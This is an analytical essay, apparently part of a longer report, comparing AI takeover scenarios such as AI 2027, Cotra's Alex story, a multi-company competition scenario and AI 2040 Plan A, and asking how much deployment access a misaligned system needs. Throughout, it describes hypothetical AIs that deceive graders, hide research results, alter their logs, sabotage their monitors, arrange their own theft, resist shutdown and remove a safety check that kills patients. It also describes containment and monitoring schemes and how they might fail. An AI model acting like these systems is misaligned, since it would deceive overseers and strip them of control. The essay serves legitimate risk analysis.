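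The remark covers only political skill. Agent-5 also has to fake a scientific instrument, sabotage the systems that monitor it and design better weapons than any human could, none of which a typical lobbyist can do. The race ending also gives it much better political judgment than the remark requires. It identifies exactly what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none appears. A system with ordinary judgment would sometimes get this wrong, and would need some luck to avoid exposure for months.

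In the formula from the start of the report, the remark supports a high P(A|D), the chance that people give a dangerous system wide access, but not a high P(S|no A), the chance that the system succeeds without that access. The remark is also compatible with prevention. If people grant access for ordinary reasons, they could also refuse it for such reasons, and a system with a lobbyist's skill would often fail to change their minds.

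### If Agent-4 is released before its aims turn adverse

OpenBrain could plausibly sell Agent-4 early in its training, while it is still much like Agent-3, and keep training it while customers use it. The company already updates Agent-2 every day. Agent-4's aims would probably still go bad, because the training is the cause. A routine update would then put a hostile system into thousands of offices without anyone having to persuade a committee to let it in.

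Several steps would become unnecessary, including the slow campaign for autonomy in November and December. Others would fail because there would be no secret model for a whistleblower to reveal, and outside researchers could test Agent-4. Even in the original story, an outside evaluator discovers within a week how much Agent-3-mini could help someone design a bioweapon.

Release might also make it harder for Agent-4 to lie. Inside OpenBrain, its copies share a memory and can keep their stories consistent. Copies working for competing banks would presumably not share a memory, and the banks could compare the copies' answers.

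Wider access would be hard to add without changing the rest of the scenario, because serving customers takes computing power that OpenBrain needs for research. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather spend the resources on going faster. If OpenBrain served the whole world with Agent-4, it could run fewer than 300,000 copies as researchers. Progress would slow, so Agent-5 would arrive later, in a world with more experience of systems like it. Capability comes first in *AI 2027* partly because wide access would slow the developer's research.

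### If nobody trusts Agent-5 outside the datacentre

If Agent-5 were instead just as capable and hostile, but OpenBrain never let it act outside the company's computers, it would have no officials to advise and no army or factories to run. The killing in 2030 couldn't happen as written, because Consensus-1 exists only after two governments agree to install it.

Agent-5 would still run as 400,000 copies, read the company's email and have designed much of the system that monitors it. But it would have to consider the escape that Agent-4 rejected, which would make the scenario capability-first. Even if it escaped, it would not have an industrial base. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that misaligned superintelligences would want their own so that they could kill everyone "without the lights going out". In the race ending, building that base takes about two years with the enthusiastic help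 of two governments.

### The slowdown ending

AI 2027 has its own version of this reversal in the slowdown ending, where people stop trusting Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' fear of misalignment. At first it leaves Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory, so half a million copies have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. Many copies have to invent new lies to protect old ones, and the alignment team uses these lies to train a lie detector.

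OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4, taken at weekly intervals, and ask each the same questions about its research. All the versions claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they disagree on the details and contradict one another under follow-up questions. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved how to understand what AI systems are thinking, and has hidden the solution so that it could align the next system to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

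According to a note in Kokotajlo and Lifland, the team enlists Agent-4's help to train its replacement, Safer-1, because humans working alone could hardly keep up. The main text doesn't introduce Safer-1 until after the shutdown, so it isn't clear when Agent-4 could have helped. If it did, a system the team had caught lying helped train the one that was supposed to be safe.

The ending shows how people might catch a hostile system while it is confined, but it doesn't really test whether confinement can hold one that is trying to get out. Agent-4 never tries to escape, even though it has been running the company's cybersecurity and knows that people suspect it. Staying made sense while it could expect OpenBrain to keep giving it more responsibility, but much less sense once the committee had voted to slow down. The researchers also act before Agent-5 exists, when human experts can still follow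 Agent-4's discoveries. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits the shutdown.

The committee does not keep AI away from the world for long either. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can see what it is plotting. The team uses it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned, and then more capable successors. In May 2028 the public gets a small version of the superintelligent Safer-4, at about the same time as Agent-5's release in the other ending. This version has secret instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. This ending also has special economic zones and robot armies.

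Both endings of AI 2027 put superhuman AI in charge of factories and weapons by the end of 2028. They differ in whether people discovered and changed its aims first. Even that is hard for the characters to confirm, because Safer-4 and its predecessors wrote most of the tests and arguments that Safer-4 passes. The alignment team knows that if it has made a mistake, it won't find out until too late. The chain of earlier models protects people, because each model was checked by a system that they had better reason to trust.

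China follows the staged order in the same ending. DeepCent fears falling behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that doesn't work. The Chinese leadership is wary of DeepCent-2 at first, but the system proves useful and produces a lot of convincing evidence that it is trustworthy. It joins the military and advises the government, then secretly offers to betray China to Safer-4 in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Most people on Earth survive because the stronger of the two superintelligences happens to be aligned.

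*AI 2027* says that its slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and that its authors don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. Larsen has since supported a different plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on in July 2026. The United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, so that superintelligence would take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year.

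### Would people really grant the access?

Some critics think AI would spread through the economy much too slowly for this scenario. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*, expect gradual economic growth like that from earlier technologies. They explain this view in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with three of the scenario's authors. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, which compares the two works, notes that Kapoor and Narayanan see many more regulatory, practical and economic obstacles to the spread of AI.

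Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten that the obstacles apply mostly to today's AI. In the scenario, software research produces superintelligence inside a datacentre while the rest of the world has hardly changed. The superintelligence then asks for money, government support and factories. Alexander expects investors to provide the money and a government to help if its rival is about to grow twice as fast. He adds that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies combined, excluding Tesla, so it could buy factories.

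Alexander's precedent for the speed of conversion is Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built during the Second World War. It was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. The scenario assumes that superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year, though Alexander admits he is sceptical of this part.

The blog Second Thoughts raises a related objection, that businesses can currently find it difficult to fit AI into their work. A commenter replied that the rapid growth in AI revenue suggests many of them are managing. Revenue is imperfect evidence, because a company can spend a lot on AI and still require a person to approve everything the AI does.

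The argument that adoption would be slow is much stronger against the events of 2028 than against those of 2027, because factories need machinery, permits and trained workers, while a cabinet member needs only a login and a video call to start asking Agent-5 for advice. If robots took ten years to arrive instead of one, the killing would come much later, but AI 2027 implies that people would already have lost their chance to regain control. The extra years would help only if someone used them to find out what Agent-5 was doing.

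*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, leaves aside the timeline and the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He says his arguments become stronger the longer AI takes to arrive. In a comment under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version of the scenario, starting with the defensive technology people could begin building now. Kokotajlo wanted it to show either how the misaligned systems fail to take over even though corporate and political leaders trust them, or why they couldn't win that trust.

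Those two versions challenge different steps in the scenario. Better protection against disease and hacking would make a trusted system less likely to succeed. It might stop the 2030 bioweapons, but Consensus-1 would still have the drones, the factories and the government's trust. If leaders withheld their trust, the scenario would stop much earlier.

In *AI 2027*, the *New York Times* reports in October 2027 that OpenBrain's secret AI, Agent-4, is out of control, and by December senior officials are talking to its successor for hours a day. A commenter under *It's 2030 and we fucked up how did it happen* imagines OpenAI choosing one employee to upload as software and put in charge of its research. The company would think very hard about whether it could trust that person. By that standard, OpenBrain is very careless with Agent-4.

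The scenario's best defence is that OpenBrain never makes one large decision of this kind. Each generation of Agent models takes over a little more of the work, and by the time of the vote the whole project depends on Agent-4. Agent-4 gets the cybersecurity job because it is the best hacker available and the company is afraid of Chinese spies. The committee can then approve the next step because nothing terrible followed the last one. This gradual handover explains the company's behaviour better than the government's, since most officials meet Agent-5 for the first time just after a public scandal about its predecessor. In a note on how the staff catch Agent-4, Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that a real company might put much more or much less effort into detecting such scheming than OpenBrain does.

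The two camps agree more about what people should do. In their joint article, Kapoor and his co-authors write that AI alignment remains unsolved and that people should not give AI autonomous control of critical systems. A government might not follow this advice if a rival were three months behind.

### Pace and order

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, after a preliminary analysis of newer data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

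Second Thoughts argued that the most important number was how much AI speeds up its own development, which the authors estimated at only 17% of what they had predicted. But on 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If so, AI is already speeding up progress by an amount that AI 2027 doesn't reach until five months later.

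All the update's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. METR's estimate also covers only one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

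Slower progress would not by itself change the order of events. In the race ending, about nine months pass between Agent-4 developing adverse aims and the public release of Agent-5. At 65% of that pace, the gap would be about 14 months, but the adverse aims would still come first. Pace could affect the order indirectly. Slower progress gives companies and ministries more time to come to depend on earlier models, and a dangerous successor might then reach them as an ordinary update. Very fast progress would be more likely to leave the dangerous model inside the developer while people decide whether to release it.

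## Other scenarios that begin inside the developer

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), published three years before *AI 2027*, describes a single company, Magma, that puts a single deceptive model, Alex, to work on research. The story has no spying or committee vote, so it depends on what training rewards and on what happens once people can no longer check the results.

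### How Alex learns to look good

Alex uses an ordinary computer, with the screen as its input and keystrokes as its output. Magma first trains it to predict text and video, then to imitate what a person would do at the keyboard. Alex then practises on games, software, mathematical puzzles and business advice, often earning reward when people like the results. Cotra calls this method human feedback on diverse tasks. Developers were already using each part of it in 2022, but on a smaller scale and with easier tasks.

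She assumes that the method keeps working until copies of Alex can do frontier science on their own. She also assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions against a takeover. She thinks that if all of this holds, a takeover is more likely than not. She wants to establish what would happen if companies were this careless, and doesn't claim that they will be.

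By the end of training, Alex knows that people grade its work and where they make mistakes. Cotra compares it to an associate at a law firm who knows that drinking with colleagues affects who makes partner. When a grader believes something false, Alex earns more reward by agreeing than by correcting the error. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun.

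Training therefore favours what Cotra calls playing the training game, in which Alex does whatever looks best to its graders and knowingly ignores what they intended when the two conflict. Magma's researchers test for lies and other bad behaviour, penalise what they find and repeat the process until their tests find no faults. But if Magma hires more careful graders, Alex will do whatever looks best to them instead. Even if Magma removed every situation in which lying earns more reward, honesty would only score as well as the training game.

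Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty is a more natural strategy, so training would tend to find it first. She thinks it is dangerous to rely on training being powerful enough to produce a world-changing scientist but too weak to find a strategy that predictably scores higher. This is a good answer to anyone who is confident that training will produce an honest model, but it doesn't settle how often training has to reward lies before they shape a model's general strategy. Cotra thinks a few cases would be enough, but only experiments could show whether she is right.

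### What Magma asks the copies to do

During training, Alex sees only downloaded copies of parts of the internet, and engineers can easily switch it off or restore an earlier version. Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to the internet and has them design better chips, robots and AI training software. Cotra calls this deployment, but the copies work for Magma in its own data centre, and the plot doesn't require it to sell access to them. On the five-level scale, Alex moves from level 1 to an unusually powerful form of level 2.

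The research accelerates as better chips let Magma run more copies of Alex, profits buy more hardware, and the copies find ways to make themselves more capable. Within months they make decades' worth of discoveries. Cotra compares the researchers who try to follow this to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of events up to 2022. The researchers can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex when profits rise and people seem better off. Meanwhile, the data centre sends out chip designs, financial transactions and orders for DNA and chemicals.

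While people control the rewards, Alex can't always get the maximum, because training works only if better results earn more. If Alex controlled the rewards, it could give itself the maximum permanently. As the copies grow stronger, a takeover eventually offers more expected reward than continuing to please people. Alex may care about something other than reward, but it will probably still get more of what it wants if people can't retrain it or shut it down.

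Cotra accepts that Alex might really want to help people. But Alex would have had to flatter its graders in training whatever its goal, so training gives no particular reason to expect a benevolent Alex.

Alex might also try to seize control too early and get caught. Magma would then penalise the attempt, which would teach Alex to avoid anything people could later detect and punish. Alex would still have reason to attempt a coup it expected to succeed, because nobody would be left to punish it. As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, good behaviour after the penalty would be weak evidence of safety.

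### If Alex stays in the laboratory, or goes out early

Cotra says that keeping Alex in the laboratory would limit the damage, but she assumes that Magma could switch it off there. She also assumes that by the end of training many copies of Alex could together defeat humanity. She doesn't explain why such a system couldn't get out of the laboratory, because in her scenario it never has to try. She therefore explores in detail what happens if a company gives Alex research work, but barely addresses whether confinement would hold.

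Cotra expected something closer to the opposite change, with wide use coming first. In her main forecast, AI improves more slowly, different models specialise, and companies train each new model on the experience of earlier ones that customers already use. The argument about graders still applies, because people would still reward what looks good. But people would lose control over years instead of months, and could experiment on weaker models along the way. Cotra considers the abrupt version much scarier for that reason, and thinks it is more likely the sooner transformative AI arrives.

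### Agent-4 resists

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain switches Agent-4 off without a struggle. In his comments on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo admits that this is a flaw and writes that Agent-4 would probably find some way to resist. In that newer scenario, Agent-4 does resist, and OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind.

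These companies need customers and investors, so by mid-2027 they have released agents that can do a large share of remote work. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. To speed up the software, Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check, and four patients in intensive care die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the model's reasoning that it knew about the risk and didn't tell the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress requires AI companies to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing.

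In September, Agent-4's aims turn hostile, and it expects OpenBrain to find out. It treats copying itself out of the company as a last resort, because it would then have little computing power, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. Chinese hackers often try to steal OpenBrain's models, and Agent-4, which helps run the company's security, lets the next attempt succeed. At DeepCent, it allies with the Chinese model Deep-1, which is also misaligned and already runs most of the company's work.

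After the leak to the *New York Times*, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has altered its logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious Elara-3 has done, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The President still orders the shutdown, because he won't run a system that is more likely than not to be misaligned.

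DeepCent freezes its copies too, but by then Agent-4 has sent itself to several cloud providers and cryptocurrency farms. In November, it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, claiming that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries accept. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre.

| System | Access in October, when the President orders the shutdown | Access in December, when the drones strike |
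|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Level 2 at OpenBrain, including security, and secretly inside DeepCent | Anyone can download it; more than a dozen governments run it, and some let it aim their weapons |
| Deep-1, renamed Deep-2 | Level 2, in practice running DeepCent | Level 5 in much of China's military technology |
| Elara-3 | Level 2 at Elaris | Level 3, advising the White House and serving governments that accept American inspections |

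Even with all this access, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and the United States has far more computing power to improve Elara-3. So they make a secret deal. People keep the Earth but permanently lose half of space to Deep-2 and a quarter to Agent-4. Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for America and its allies. A jointly designed system enforces both the secret deal and a public treaty.

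As in AI 2027, Agent-4 becomes dangerous at level 2, but here it gains more access by arranging its own theft. The United States publicly calls it dangerous, and governments later willingly give it much of the remaining access. The scenario therefore combines the capability-first and staged orders.

### What changes when the public sees more

The author, Steven, concludes that competition between companies adds pressure to neglect safety, but that releasing powerful models outside the developer probably reduces the risk. The hospital deaths and job losses make the public and the government respond much more forcefully when the Agent-4 memo leaks. In AI 2027, the weaker models have the opposite effect because they seem harmless. Releasing a model alerts people to the danger only if something goes visibly wrong and investigators can trace the cause.

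A commenter under the AI Futures Project post doubted that four deaths would cause such a shift, guessing that an AI would have to accidentally kill about 10,000 people and that even then governments would probably choose a bad policy. The happy part of the ending also requires an aligned competitor. Steven says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Without Elara-3, the American government would face Agent-4 and Deep-2 with weaker or less trustworthy systems of its own.

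If OpenBrain had released Agent-4 before its aims turned hostile, Agent-4 wouldn't have needed to arrange a theft, and other governments might already have depended on it by October. If OpenBrain had instead kept Agent-4 on isolated machines with no security duties, the model couldn't have helped the hackers or altered its logs. But the same hackers had stolen Agent-2 earlier in 2027 without inside help. OpenBrain would probably have noticed a second theft, which would have warned the Americans but wouldn't have brought the model back.

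### AI 2040: spreading AI before making it smarter

Governments could also try to choose the order of events. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes how they might do this. Four of its six listed authors also wrote *AI 2027*, but it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

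In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated their own jobs last, but they are automating them first. Plan A therefore prohibits the rapid improvement that comes from AI doing AI research, while millions and later billions of weaker systems spread through the economy.

One reason is that if only a few companies have the best AI, a few executives or one president could control what Kokotajlo calls armies of supergeniuses. Plan A therefore lets other companies and countries catch up. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists this principle as "diffuse AI broadly". The other reason is that people would gain experience with AI. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors explains that many people would have access to roughly human-level AI for years, and that he hopes they would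 make progress on problems such as whether AI can reason well about philosophy.

Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't correct faults as they appear, as OpenAI would after the Hugging Face incident. He replied that a misaligned system might hide its faults. He also expects developers to change how they build AI several times before superintelligence, and any of these changes could force researchers to start again. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment without AI help even in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy, fast AI researchers might do it in a few years.

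Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the safeguards in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5%, and estimates that a secret project with so little hardware would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

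Companies also have to publish their AI research, though not their customers' conversations. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main way the two countries decide on their rules. Publishing research makes dangerous experiments easier to spot and lets safety researchers learn from one another. But a secret project can also use everything the honest ones discover, so the plan depends heavily on hidden chips being scarce.

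This plan gives everyone in the world access to AI but keeps the models in guarded data centres. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Developers keep the models' reasoning readable. Alexander thinks these measures could contain systems at the level of top human experts but not a superintelligence.

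These measures would stop an escape like Clippy's in Branwen's story. They offer less protection against the kind of failure Christiano describes, where AI systems run factories and report false results. A model whose weights never leave the building could still give bad advice to a million officials. Plan A has to rely on readable reasoning, outside monitoring and competition between models to guard against that danger.

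### Whether the plan invites gradual disempowerment

Plan A also creates most of the conditions for gradual disempowerment. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Everyone else lives on a citizens' dividend, which in Alexander's account grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. People become very rich, but their governments no longer depend on their work or the taxes on their wages. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten mentions in passing that gradual disempowerment would concern even someone who wasn't worried about a takeover.

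Kokotajlo says that AI companies couldn't manipulate elections in this world, because people could choose among many equivalent products and read each one's values, much as they read the ingredients on food. This would protect well against one company gaining too much power. It doesn't explain why a state that could automate its police and army would keep listening to citizens it doesn't need. Alexander's account relies on trustworthy AI forecasters to help voters choose wisely, but good forecasts don't give voters bargaining power.

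Under the plan, if the deal collapses, the countries are supposed to destroy the data centres they have built since signing it, so that nobody can restart the race with far more computing power. This might work early in the decade, but by 2037 those data centres would be producing most of what people live on, and a government that destroyed them would also destroy its citizens' income. That would give every country a strong reason to keep the deal, but it would also make the threat to destroy the data centres harder to believe.

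At the end, perhaps around 2040, researchers become very certain that the systems are aligned, and people deliberately give AI the final say over matters such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons or carry out a coup. Elected leaders still make ordinary policy. If the researchers were wrong, this handover would probably be the point of no return, and the system would already be at level 5.

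Plan A's supporters can fairly reply that people would also lose their jobs in an uncontrolled race, with much less time to prepare. As Kokotajlo told Axios, a delay also gives society more time to solve the problems superintelligence would bring. Plan A accepts that AI will be everywhere, unlike proposals that aim only to restrict access. It tries to make it less likely that a dangerous system ever exists, or that one would succeed.

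If the order were reversed and superintelligence came before wide use, the chip inspections could still work, but the scenario would otherwise look much like AI 2027. The public would not have had years of experience with AI, competitors would not have had time to catch up, and human-level systems would not have had a long period to work on alignment.

The authors put the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at between 5% and 20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. A commenter under the AI Futures Project announcement thinks the plan neglects politics, and argues that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies. If it did, one state could end up with the power that Plan A tries to spread among many companies.

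### Whether internal deployment is access enough

The levels are again inferred, and the last row assumes that Plan A fails because the systems are secretly misaligned.

| Scenario | Access when aims go wrong | Access when great harm becomes possible | Access at the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Alex | Level 1, during training | Levels 1–2, around the time Magma connects the copies to the internet | Level 2, with no exact date |
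| Agent-4 among competitors | Level 2 | Level 2 | People keep the Earth, but lose most of space once the enforcement system is in place in 2028 |
| Plan A, if it fails | Levels 4–5, assuming that this happens in the 2030s | Levels 4–5 | Level 5, at the handover |

Internal deployment is most dangerous when it is long and uninterrupted. Alex and Agent-4 both start at level 2, but Alex wins while Agent-4 has to settle for a share, mainly because Magma keeps running Alex. Alex keeps access to the company's computers and its managers' trust during the months it spends improving itself. Agent-4 loses both in October, before it has built anything better, and spends the rest of the year looking for governments that will give it computing power.

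A developer's own AI systems have three especially useful kinds of access. They can change the code that monitors them, as Agent-4 does when it alters its logs. They run on a huge amount of computing power, which an escaped copy would struggle to replace. They also help train the next model, so Agent-4 could have gained a far more powerful ally without leaving OpenBrain.

These systems have no armies or factories. Alex can act without them because Magma lets Alex's designs, payments and orders leave the company. Magma could require a person to understand each one first, but within months nobody there would be able to. The company would then have to either stop the most profitable research in history or trust Alex. Cotra's story assumes that it trusts Alex. Stopping would remove much of what makes level 2 so powerful.

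Internal access therefore seems to be enough for a capable system to corrupt the evidence against it, shape its successor and probably escape. Defeating governments also requires either a long period of uninterrupted trust or help from people outside the developer. One of the smaller policies Rodriguez and Cox list would limit internal deployment directly by requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

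## Whether a capable planner can succeed without access

A dangerous system that escapes without customers, officials or an army supporting it still has to defeat people who can cut its power. The probability that it succeeds is P(S|no A) in the formula introduced earlier. The protection that limits on deployment can give depends largely on this probability.

### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) contrasts two views of how growing AI capability might lead to loss of control. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* treats this contrast as central to the disagreement. In the first view, a more capable system is almost automatically more powerful. In the second, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold, capability doesn't guarantee power, and safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and rules. For example, a model that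 could run a country's tax system better than any official has no power over taxes until a finance ministry installs it.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the argument that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Taken literally, this sets P(S|no A) at about zero. The guide also directly challenges Bostrom's intelligence explosion, arguing that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

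Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control to show how slowly an institution can adopt something useful. It still runs on technology from the mid-20th century, even though the delay is very expensive. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt a technology, just as criminals don't need a hospital's approval to encrypt its records. Slow adoption is therefore a much better argument against a sudden economic transformation than against a break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader could believe one without the other. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't look especially hard.

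Their confidence also depends on which AI systems they think can exist. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they don't claim to predict what comes after a world with AI far more advanced than today's. Someone who thinks Sable could never exist will assign a lower P(D), the probability that a dangerous system arrives at all. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what would happen if Sable did exist.

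Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions bear on a confined planner. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Heavy calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they think a good forecasting team with fairly simple tools already gets nearly everything that the available data can offer. Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have brought people anywhere near the best possible forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misunderstood them, because human ability comes more from tools than from biology, and those tools now include AI.

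If the prediction about forecasting is right, a hostile planner can't see much further ahead than the people trying to stop it. But it would know that a contest was under way, and they might not, which is a large advantage. The prediction about persuasion matters less, because people could give an escaped system most of the help it needs without seeing this as against their interests. For example, a freelancer might rent a server for a stranger because they expect to be paid.

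In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues from history that power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than from brilliant scheming. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

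A commenter replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could pursue shared goals together, making them more like Britain as a whole than like a single inventor such as Trevithick. The comparison is fair on numbers, but Britain's inventors also had banks, courts and a navy. Patel doubts that a single system could come to dominate just by thinking, though he doesn't claim that AI will be harmless. He expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, which would be an access-first future.

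### What a plan needs besides intelligence

Critics often complain that takeover stories skip the practical work. Someone who has read all of a bank's published procedures, for example, still doesn't know which rules the staff ignore or who would notice an odd payment. A confined system would plan from documents and discover its mistakes only by acting. Its first attempts would probably fail, and people who could switch it off would see some of those failures.

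A model can learn a great deal from written records without being deployed. Court records describe how frauds worked and how investigators caught them, officials publish memoirs, and companies publish reports on their own security failures. Training on all this gives a model more information about how banks fail than most bankers have, but much less about what is happening at a particular bank this week. Developers can also train it on conversations that millions of people had with earlier products. Critics ask where a machine would learn to handle people, and these conversations would be a source, but only if weaker systems already have wide access.

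New weapons are a harder problem because they need factories, materials and repeated tests. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from its first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed human knowledge of Go after only about a day of training, but it could learn by playing against itself because Go has fixed rules and a board that both sides can see. Scientists need physical tests to learn how an untested material will behave.

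Adding more minds may help less than people expect. Researchers now publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about 70 years ago, but scientific progress hasn't obviously sped up to match. This evidence is only suggestive, because paper counts are a poor measure of research effort, and capable AI systems would also build instruments and write simulations.

Defenders of the takeover scenarios reply that intelligence can replace some of the trials. People who race through video games finish far sooner than ordinary good players, even without exploiting bugs, because they know exactly what to do. But this analogy partly supports the sceptics, because these players usually become fast by practising the same game repeatedly, and they can lose without consequence. Simulation is a better answer where scientists already know the physical laws, as they do for small groups of atoms,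 but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a cabinet will decide in a meeting.

Relying on human help has its own problems. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through their presence and their record of victories, whereas an escaped AI would have to rely more on pay, threats or charm over a video call. A government could freeze its money, and if it used a human front man, it would depend on him. Some of the many people in history who ruled through a monarch lost power as soon as the monarch stopped listening to them.

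A capable planner could also fail because it is unreliable at routine tasks. In their Asterisk article, Kapoor and his co-authors expected AI to go on failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, unless much stronger AI arrived first. They noted that high benchmark scores don't mean AI can automate real work. Rare errors hurt a secret plan more than they hurt an ordinary business, which can apologise for a wrong invoice. If an AI's front company sent one, an auditor might trace it back to the AI.

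### How much a failure costs

The sceptical case is strongest if defenders can see and trace failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden system repeatedly tries to secure a safe base, and each attempt has a 2% chance of working. If each failure has a 20% chance of leading defenders to trace and stop the system, it eventually succeeds about 9% of the time. If that chance is only 2%, an equally skilful system succeeds about half the time.

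Defenders already have trouble identifying human attackers, who can route an attack through other people's computers. An AI system has extra cover because investigators may blame a person, or identify the right model but mistake its behaviour for an ordinary fault, as people do in Christiano's stories. But a system confined to one laboratory has far fewer places to hide a failure than a criminal gang does, and its developer can record everything it does. The low tracing rate is plausible only once the system has got out or can alter those records.

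### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky avoids most of the debate about superhuman intelligence by assuming that AI is only about as capable as a person who works remotely from a computer. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He asks whether they could win, and leaves for later why they might want to.

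His answer depends on a feature of machine learning. Training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training owns enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a forecasting report by Cotra, adjusted for human-level AI arriving fairly early, in about 2036. Training takes 10^30 calculations, and each copy needs 10^14 calculations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year on the same amount of computing is

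10^30 / (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^8

or about 300 million. That is more than a thousand times as many workers as Intel or Google had, over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on running more copies with the hardware they had.

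The estimate is only as reliable as the ratio it assumes between the computing needed to train the model and the computing needed to run each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much, there would be 30 million of them, which is still as many people as a large country's workforce. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he expects that by about 2027 a developer could use its training hardware to run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. In thinking time, that equals at least tens of millions of people, and the top of the range matches Karnofsky's figure. Amodei adds that the physical world, or other software, might respond too slowly for the copies to use all that speed. The critics make a similar point about weapons.

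But Karnofsky's calculation counts the copies that a *developer* could run. A model on an evaluator's isolated machine doesn't control the training hardware, and it may be the only copy running until someone starts the other 300 million. His argument therefore applies most directly to internal deployment, when staff have put the copies to work but nobody outside has received them. The formula still counts this as "no A", because people haven't granted wide access. So the single term P(S|no A) covers both a lone model in a test and hundreds of millions of copies working inside one company, though the second could easily be many times more dangerous.

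### What the copies would still need

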